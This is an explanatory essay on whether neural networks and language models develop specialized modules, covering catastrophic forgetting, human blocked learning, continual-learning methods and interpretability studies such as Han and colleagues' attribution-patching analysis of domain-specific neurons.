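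The clearest division between modules separated the reward and punishment signals from the inputs for food. It appeared in 31% of the networks with a connection cost and 4% of the others. The modules did not correspond to summer and winter. *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* makes the same point, that different modules for different tasks did not emerge.

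Designers can build those modules themselves. In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to report whether the last $N$ digits in a stream of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Training started at $N = 2$ and raised $N$ by one each time. Some networks received a new module for each $N$, while earlier modules stayed frozen. Others had one shared core that kept training on every earlier task. With 10 or more neurons per module, the modular networks mastered a new task in every epoch, whereas the shared networks stalled. Freezing guarantees that earlier tasks aren't forgotten, but the experimenters chose which module would learn each task.

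### People who learn better in blocks

People can benefit from learning tasks in sequence, although the experiments so far treat sequence as a problem that learners must overcome. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) asked about 200 adults to work out, by trial and error, which trees would grow in each of two virtual gardens. Only leaf density mattered in one garden, and only branch density in the other. Everyone had 200 training trials per garden. One group finished all the trials for one garden before starting on the other. The other groups switched gardens every 20 trials, every two trials or at random.

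All the groups then took a test with new trees, no feedback and the gardens in random order. The group that had trained in long blocks did best, scoring on average about half a standard deviation above the random group. It did so although it had switched gardens only once during training, while the random group had practiced with the gardens in random order, as in the test. The long-block group's errors suggested that it had learned two separate rules, while the random group leaned towards a single compromise rule for both gardens.

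Blocked training no longer improved accuracy when Flesch and colleagues changed the rules so that each depended on a combination of leaves and branches, though people's errors still suggested that they separated the rules better after long blocks. Other researchers have found that mixed practice is better for some sports skills, translation and mathematical concepts. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* reports another advantage for blocks, in a study where people read 200 short stories and repeatedly predicted what would happen next.

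An image-recognition network showed the opposite pattern to people. It reached near-perfect accuracy on the tree task with mixed training, but with blocked training its accuracy on the earlier garden fell to chance after each switch. It forgot less if it first learned, without rewards, to represent trees by their leaves and branches.

The network that used different hidden units for each of two interleaved tasks comes from *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, a follow-up by the same group. After mixed training, 20% of its hidden units were selective for one task, compared with none after blocked training. The signal that identifies the task never changes within a long block, so the network can solve the current task without using it, and training doesn't push the network to assign different units to different tasks.

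This result counts against the idea that sequential experience leads to specialized parts. In this network, functional specialization emerged with shuffled training but not with sequential training. Adding a Hebbian step after each gradient update reversed the effect by strengthening the connections between the task signal and the units active during that task. The units then divided between the tasks, and the network kept the first task while learning the second. This required a careful balance between Hebbian and gradient learning, and the network forgot more as the blocks grew longer.

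The same study offers an explanation for why people struggle with mixed practice. If neurons carry over some of the previous trial's task signal, rapid switching blurs the two tasks. When the study's network had this property, mixed training produced fewer task-selective units. A brain with both features could turn long blocks of experience into separate populations of neurons. Standard transformer training has neither feature, but it also doesn't have the problem they address.

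### Protection without separate parts

Brains have other ways to limit forgetting, and each is a reason to attribute less of their modularity to sequential experience. The best known is replay. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records new experiences quickly, while the cortex learns slowly from a mixture of new experience and recalled memories. This mixing partly shuffles the brain's experience. In the two-weight example, replaying task A during training on task B would restore the sum of the two gradients and lead to (2, 0).

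Synapses may also become harder to change once they matter for an old skill. Some artificial methods imitate this by slowing changes to the weights that earlier tasks rely on, and neuroscientists link the idea to synapses that change on different timescales. This protects individual connections wherever they are, so the network doesn't need to form groups to keep old skills.

Another method, from *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021), restricts the direction of each weight change so that learning a new task doesn't alter the network's responses to the old task's data. In the two-weight example, task A depends on the sum of the weights, so training on task B may raise $w_1$ only if it lowers $w_2$ by the same amount. Starting from (1, 1), the network moves to (2, 0) and solves both tasks, although it learned them in sequence and they still share a weight.

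Brain scans are consistent with something similar. Flesch's group found that after blocked training, areas at the front and side of the human brain represented the two tasks along perpendicular directions of activity. The same neurons can contribute to both directions, so the finding doesn't show that each task has its own neurons.

### How shuffled language models really are

Only pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, is shuffled in this way. Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and after that use reinforcement learning. These stages come in sequence, and a later one doesn't directly preserve what the model learned earlier, just as the loss on task B didn't preserve task A. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) warns that a model can improve on its new objective while its reasoning, factual accuracy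 or ability to follow instructions gets worse.

Developers build in some protection. Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO often include a penalty when the model's output probabilities move too far from those of an earlier version. Some GRPO variants omit this penalty and rely partly on small learning rates to limit the drift. Pretraining may help too. French cites work by McRae and Hetherington in which small networks showed no catastrophic interference if they had first trained on random samples from a highly structured domain, because new examples then resembled what the networks had already learned.

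If learning in stages encouraged separate parts, we might expect each later stage to add circuits of its own. Most of the evidence suggests that later stages adjust what pretraining left behind. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), whose subtitle describes post-training as tuning a mechanism that already exists, lists several examples:

- Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for keeping track of which entity has which property.
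- Jain and colleagues concluded the same year that fine-tuning can act as a thin wrapper around abilities the model already has.
- Gupta and Gupta found in 2026 that when later training made models better at relying on the text in front of them, the improvement mostly reused machinery from the starting model.
- Lee and colleagues studied DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and found that it routed around an ability from pretraining and left it in place.

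Lee's result matters for Ngo's plan because it means a model can stop displaying an unwanted ability while still having it. Such a model resembles the networks that relearned quickly after apparently forgetting everything. More training might bring the ability back, so good behavior after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the unwanted part is gone.

The training method also matters. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) found that PPO and GRPO made activity stronger and spread it more evenly across the connections between a model's components. The changes after DPO were weaker or inconsistent. If reinforcement learning concentrated each new skill in its own part of the model, we would expect activity to become less even, if anything. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* argues that reinforcement learning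 preserves existing circuits better than supervised fine-tuning does, but it also points out that studies of training methods usually report only benchmark scores, and studies of circuits rarely compare training objectives. Researchers who trace one known circuit could also miss a new one elsewhere in the model.

After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed. The model can use new information from a conversation without overwriting anything in its weights, because the text is part of its input. Salatiello writes that current AI systems still suffer from catastrophic forgetting, and names continual learning, the ability to keep learning new tasks without losing old ones, as one of the goals of modular designs.

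A model that updated its weights from each day's use would face a problem much closer to the brain's and would benefit more from having separate parts. Even then, its developers could mix old training text into every update, whereas a brain can replay only what it remembers.

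## Specialization measured in language models that lack the five constraints

Researchers can use ordinary language models to test for specialization without the five constraints. Han and colleagues tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. None of the six divides its layers into experts.

### The tasks

The study used 46 tasks in four domains, each of which relies on a different network in the human brain. Every task consists of minimal pairs, meaning two versions of a problem that differ in one small respect and have different correct answers.

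| Domain | Tasks | Original version | Alternative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" → "stand" | "The actress" → "stands" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 → 3 | 130 − 129 → 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A hollow rubber duck in a bath → floats | A heavy iron chain in a pool → sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali just won the competition → joyful | Ali just lost the competition → sad |

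The formal tasks include nine in arithmetic, four in logic and seven in computer code and simple algorithms. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains according to what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but nobody has tested many of the individual tasks in a brain scanner, so some of the assignments are educated guesses.

A task counted for a model only if the model answered both versions correctly in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model qualified on all 46 tasks and the OLMo model on 35. Average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in all four domains, so the domains were similarly difficult.

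### How attribution patching finds a task's neurons

To test directly whether a neuron matters, researchers can run the model on the original problem, replace that neuron's activation with its value on the alternative problem, and see how far the model's preference moves towards the wrong answer. But even the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million MLP neurons, so this would take 1.3 million runs per problem. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

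1. Run the model on the original problem and record every MLP neuron's activation at the last token before the answer.
2. Do the same for the alternative problem.
3. Use backpropagation to calculate how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if each activation changed slightly.
4. For each neuron, multiply the difference between the two activations by this sensitivity.
5. Add up the results over all the pairs in the task, rank the neurons and keep the top 0.1%.

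In symbols, neuron $i$ receives the score

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right) \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is its activation and $M$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 after "the keys" and 0.5 after "the key", and the sensitivity is 0.2. Its score is 0.5. Another neuron may respond much more strongly to the difference, with activations of 4.0 and 0, but score only 0.04 because the sensitivity is 0.01. A third neuron could have a large influence on the answer and still score 0, if its activation is 2.0 in both versions.

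As the third neuron shows, the method misses anything that the two versions require equally, such as recognizing that the text is English, because it cancels out. Neuroscientists do something similar when they subtract the brain's response to one kind of stimulus from its response to another. The method also considers only the last token, so it can miss neurons that contributed earlier in the text. And it assumes that the effect of changing an activation is proportional to the size of the change, which is only approximately true.

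### Overlap between tasks

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks' sets of neurons by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The difference was statistically significant in each model and each domain.

These percentages need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose a model has 2 million neurons, so each task's set has 2,000. Two sets chosen at random would share about two neurons, an overlap of 0.05%. An overlap of 3.0% means two tasks share about 117 neurons, and 12.9% means about 457. Tasks in different domains therefore share about 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance. The percentages are raw overlaps, and the researchers normalized the data only for one diagram.

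The top neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the middle and late layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. But even if they all came from one third of the model, random sets would overlap by only about 0.15%. Language is the most separate domain, and its tasks overlap with those in other domains by only 1.0%, which is still about 20 times chance for the model as a whole. So the four sets of neurons are largely distinct, as the study concludes, but not independent.

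The gap between domains also depends on how many neurons count as important:

| Share of neurons kept | Expected by chance | Across domains | Within a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

Among the top 5% of neurons, tasks in the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as tasks in different domains. Some of this narrowing follows mathematically from comparing larger sets, but Han and colleagues think it also shows that specialization is concentrated in the few neurons that matter most.

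Formal reasoning weighs heavily in the averages because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and so provides about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Many of these pairs are closely related tasks, such as the same kind of addition written in digits and in words. If each domain counted equally, the average overlap within a domain would be about 11.4%.

### What happens when researchers disable the neurons

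Han and colleagues also disabled the neurons, because overlap doesn't show that they matter. They tested the model on one task with the top 0.1% of neurons for a different task set to the values they would have on the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. Formal reasoning again raises the same-domain average, which would be about 19 points if the domains had equal weight.

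| Domain whose neurons the researchers disabled | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The result for social reasoning is not statistically significant. Disabling neurons from the other three domains also lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half the drop from disabling neurons from other social tasks. Language and formal reasoning seem to separate clearly, physical reasoning less clearly, and social reasoning only tentatively.

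The effect of disabling neurons depends heavily on the method. Setting them to their values on the alternative problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which does more damage than removing information. In a comparison of methods on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting the same neurons to zero reduced accuracy on other tasks in the domain by 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal reasoning, 3.7 for physical reasoning and 1.5 for social reasoning. Accuracy on tasks in other domains fell by less than one point.

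Ngo planned to set unwanted parts to zero, so these smaller figures are the relevant ones. Removing 0.1% of the neurons is selective but leaves most of the ability intact. Removing more does more damage both within the domain and outside it. When the researchers replaced the top 5% of neurons with their alternative values, accuracy fell by 43 points within the domain and nearly 17 points outside it. However, they chose these neurons one task at a time, and removing a set chosen for a whole domain might eliminate more of the ability.

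In one example, they set to zero the 5% of neurons that mattered most on average for a domain, then asked the model how days in a hot car would affect a rubber band. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes, whereas removing its physical-reasoning neurons left its sentences grammatical but its conclusions wrong.

### Could the grouping come from the tasks' wording?

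Tasks in the same domain often resemble each other, and seven of the nine physical tasks even share a template with two solved examples. The researchers therefore checked whether prompt similarity could explain the results. An algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap, without information about the domains. The adjusted Rand index between these groups and the domains, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random grouping, was 0.78. Grouping by the similarity of the prompts' meaning, as measured by a separate language model, gave 0.39, and grouping by shared vocabulary gave 0.12.

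Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after controlling for similarity in either vocabulary or meaning. The effect was much smaller after controlling for meaning (0.14 in standardized units) than for vocabulary (0.38), so similar meaning accounts for part of the pattern.

The controls compare prompts but not answers. Attribution patching favors neurons that influence the next token, so two arithmetic tasks might share neurons partly because both need numbers as answers. This can't explain all the sharing, because some logic tasks end in "Yes" or "No" and some code tasks end in words.

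Han and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, and the difference was barely significant.

This makes it unlikely that the tasks and the method would produce four domains regardless of the network. It doesn't show that ability causes specialization, because GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models and didn't go through their later training. An untrained copy of one of the large models would be another useful comparison.

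### Energy and interference

Han and colleagues conclude that pressure to save energy isn't necessary for functional specialization. This follows if their measurements are sound. The same reasoning applies to the other missing constraints, although the models' learning was partly sequential because they were fine-tuned after pretraining. Energy limits may still make specialization in the brain sharper. The study also didn't test whether each neuron carries a single variable, which is what theories based on energy limits and nonnegative firing rates are meant to explain.

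The paper's proposed explanation is that the need to avoid interference may be enough by itself to produce modules in any system that must solve many kinds of problem. During learning, updates that improve one ability can damage another that uses the same neurons. During processing, signals from simultaneous computations could become mixed up if they shared neurons. For example, predicting a word near the end of a detective novel may require grammar, logic, the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet, all at once.

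The part about learning relies on work by McCloskey and Cohen and by French on sequential learning. When training data is shuffled, it applies only to abilities that no single setting of the shared weights can suit.

The part about processing doesn't depend on the order of training, so it fits language models better. If it is right, the strongest separation should be between computations that often happen together, because those that never do can share neurons with little harm. Grammar accompanies nearly every other use of text, and language was indeed the most separate domain. But language neurons were also the only ones with a substantial presence in the early layers, which would reduce their overlap with the others regardless of why they are there.

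No experiment in the study varied the amount of interference. Researchers could vary it by training small models on texts in which two kinds of reasoning either always or never occur together, then comparing how far the neurons for each kind separate. Without such a test, other explanations remain possible, such as clustered data, which Abedsoltan and colleagues used in their experiments. Texts about different subjects probably form clusters too.

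The paper compares its finding to convergent evolution, in which species such as bats and whales independently develop the same trait. The comparison is weaker for language models, because they learn from text that people wrote. If human brains divide up problems in a certain way, some of that division may show in what people write, and a model could learn it.

### Specialized neurons without separate wiring

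Han and colleagues found functional specialization, which they call modular organization. They didn't measure structural modularity, which would require comparing the connections within each set of neurons with those between sets. One could measure the strength of a direct connection through the residual stream by taking the dot product of a neuron's output vector and a later neuron's input weights. The ablation results would be the same whether the modularity score $Q$ for these connections was high or close to zero.

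The four sets of neurons have no topographic organization and don't occupy separate layers, so researchers have to test the neurons individually. Their method of testing affects what they find.

### Studies that found less separation

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared language skills with other abilities in five models of 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. Their language tasks included making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word. The other tasks included naming a country's capital and keeping track of which object was in which box. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the model received activations from a different input. They measured how well a circuit worked by its faithfulness:

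$$F = \frac{m_C - m_{\emptyset}}{m - m_{\emptyset}}$$

where $m$ is the full model's score, $m_C$ is the score with only the circuit working normally, and $m_{\emptyset}$ is the score with nothing working normally. If the full model scores 0.8, the disrupted model −0.6 and the circuit 0.6, the faithfulness is 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86. The researchers required at least 0.85. This is a stricter test than disabling neurons, because it shows that a circuit is sufficient for the task as well as necessary.

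The median overlap in connections was 15% between circuits for two language tasks, compared with 11% between circuits for a language task and another kind of task. By this measure, the models had no unified language network like the brain's. Every circuit included all the model's MLP layers, which Hanna and colleagues describe as a shared backbone. The connections common to all circuits ran through the whole depth of the model, and most joined one MLP layer to another.

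Testing whether the circuit for one task could perform another gave a different result. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between two language tasks and 0.14 between two non-language tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a language task and a non-language task, depending on the direction. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all the language tasks together. Two circuits can share few connections and still be functionally similar if the shared connections are the most important ones.

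Much of this is compatible with Han and colleagues' results. The MLP layers in their models have about 28,000 to 33,000 neurons each, so every task can use the same layer but mostly different neurons. The two studies also divided the tasks differently. Hanna and colleagues put facts, logic and keeping track of objects in a single category, while Han and colleagues found that different kinds of reasoning rely on different neurons.

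*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) found more sharing of units within grammar. Subject-verb agreement is much closer to other kinds of agreement than to knowing that a rose is a flower, which was one of Hanna and colleagues' language tasks. The paper shares two authors with Han's study, so it isn't evidence from a separate group.

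The clearest negative result comes from *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. To find units for social reasoning, the study compared the models' responses to ten stories about a person's false belief with their responses to ten about an outdated photograph. Both kinds require reasoning about something that is no longer true, but only the first involves a mind. To find units for mathematics, it compared responses to hard and easy arithmetic. It then set the most responsive 1% of units to zero.

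Disabling these units lowered performance no more than disabling random ones. On one set of mathematics problems, disabling the least responsive units lowered performance the most. On all three tests of social reasoning, disabling the mathematics units lowered performance more than disabling the social ones.

Several differences in method could explain why Han's group found specialization where Jamaa's didn't. Jamaa and colleagues chose units by how strongly they responded, without checking whether the model's answers depended on those units. They also looked at the output of each layer, where many neurons contribute to each value, whereas Han's group looked at neurons inside the MLP. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their stimuli were too few and too narrow. Setting units to zero can also cause damage unrelated to the task. Hanna and colleagues note that some units have activations up to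 20 times larger than others in the same layer, that searches based on differences in activation tend to pick these units, and that disturbing them harms the whole model.

Hanna and colleagues made this criticism of *The LLM Language Network*, an earlier study by AlKhamissi's group. That study found language units by comparing responses to sentences and to lists of nonwords, and setting those units to zero impaired language performance. Its results for mathematics and social reasoning were mixed. The two groups of studies partly agree about social reasoning, since Han's group also found that setting social neurons to zero had little effect, about 1.5 points.

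The same order, with language clearest and reasoning about minds weakest, appeared in a model trained with a spatial layout. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) arranged the units of a 3-billion-parameter model for text, images and sound on one simulated sheet of cortex. They fine-tuned it so that neighboring units responded alike, and clusters formed for language, mathematics and reasoning about minds. They then measured how well each cluster distinguished its own kind of material from contrasting material, relative to how much responses varied. The scores were 1.39 for language, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.15 for reasoning about minds.

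The researchers disabled units only in the part of the model that handles images. Suppressing 10% of the face-selective units almost eliminated face recognition but largely preserved the recognition of bodies, scenes and objects. They didn't test whether the language and reasoning clusters could be removed in the same way. In which categories its units responded to, a version fine-tuned without the spatial pressure resembled the brain's visual regions about as closely as the version fine-tuned with it. This fits the earlier evidence that a spatial pressure mainly changes where selective units lie.

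Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied larger components in three versions of Llama 2. They removed parts of each model to see which components mattered for which test questions, then linked the components to the mental skills the questions required. The components fell into communities with distinct mixtures of skills, but the skills that clustered together didn't match psychologists' categories, such as memory or social cognition.

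Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the communities were useful for training. They trained the models further on particular skills, changing either the community linked to those skills, an equally large random selection of components, or the whole model. Changing the linked community worked no better than changing the random selection, and changing the whole model worked best. So developers can't infer from an ability's existing location where training would best improve it. These results don't rule out specialized neurons. If neurons for all four domains occupy the same layers, as Han's group found, a large component would normally contain some of each.

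### A shared workspace

Specialized neurons could also depend on representations that many of them share. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such shared representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In neuroscience, global workspace theory proposes that many specialized processors work separately and share some of their results with all the others through a common space. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the idea by comparing automatic processes such as breathing with a deliberate plan that a person can describe and reason about.

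To find the shared representations, the researchers calculated how a small change at one point in the residual stream would affect the model's later words, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. For every token in the vocabulary, this gives a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to output that token later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any time. For example, while the model counted to five, the directions for "halfway" and "done" were among them, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

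With these representations suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it did much worse at complex reasoning that it didn't write out. Many circuits read from and write to these directions, more than for other directions in the stream. The researchers don't claim that the model has the brain's whole arrangement, and note that it has no obviously separable input processors.

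The shared directions lie in the residual stream, while Han's specialized neurons are in the MLP layers, so a model can have both. For example, neurons for physical reasoning could compute that a chain will sink and write the result in a form that neurons for social reasoning can use. This would make the specialized neurons less like Fodor's sealed modules. It would also complicate removal, because damage to the shared directions would affect every kind of reasoning that uses them.

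### When the task itself separates units

Han and colleagues cite two earlier examples of smaller networks that specialized without anyone assigning roles. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks on many tasks and found groups of neurons that each took part in only one task. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained image networks to recognize both faces and objects, and the networks divided into two largely separate parts. Neither result explains why some networks divide and others don't.

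In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi studied artificial networks that had to behave differently in different contexts. They found that specialized groups of neurons emerged only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning that it could vary in only a few independent ways. This specialization did not require anatomical constraints.

A small example shows why the input matters. Suppose a network receives a context $c$ and two features $x$ and $y$, each either 1 or −1. It must report $x$ when $c = 1$ and $y$ when $c = -1$. No weighted sum of the three inputs can do this, because the context must change which feature counts. But two ReLU units are enough:

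$$\text{output} = \max(0,\, x + c) + \max(0,\, y - c) - 1$$

When $c = 1$, the first unit has activity $1 + x$ and the second is silent, so the output is $x$. When $c = -1$, the first is silent and the output is $y$. Each unit is active in only one context, so disabling it does not affect the other task.

Now suppose the network receives eight inputs, one for each combination of $c$, $x$ and $y$, with exactly one active at a time. The network can give each input a weight equal to the correct answer. It doesn't need a unit for each context, because the input already separates the cases.

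Johnston and Fusi also found that networks with specialized groups later learned related tasks quickly and generalized well to new kinds of output, while networks without such groups learned unrelated tasks quickly. Some networks separated their tasks by using perpendicular directions of activity in the same population of neurons, as Flesch's group found in human brain scans.

It is unclear whether language models meet this condition. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and by the middle layers it may already contain many combinations of features, which would reduce the need for separate groups. But a task may depend on only a few of those dimensions. Han and colleagues didn't measure this, and their tasks differ more in subject matter than in context, so the condition doesn't directly explain their four domains.

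### How far the results reach larger models

The six models in Han's study date from 2024 or early 2025, and the largest has 123 billion parameters. The study shows no steady trend in specialization with size. The ratio of same-domain to cross-domain overlap fell from 4.8 to 4.1 between the 32-billion and 72-billion Qwen models, but rose from 3.5 to 4.3 between the 24-billion and 123-billion Mistral models. The highest ratio, 5.9, was in the 32-billion OLMo model, so differences between model families seem to matter at least as much as size over this range.

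Other differences make it risky to extend the result to the most capable commercial models. Many recent models use mixture-of-experts layers, and dividing neurons into experts could change how they specialize. Many also write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Han's group tested only the last token before a short answer, and a model might use its neurons differently while reasoning over thousands of tokens.

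Attribution patching also requires access to a model's activations and gradients, which companies don't normally give outsiders for closed models. Testing the four domains in those models would therefore depend on the developers. Anthropic has studied its closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in detail, but it looked for shared representations and didn't compare the neurons used for different kinds of task.
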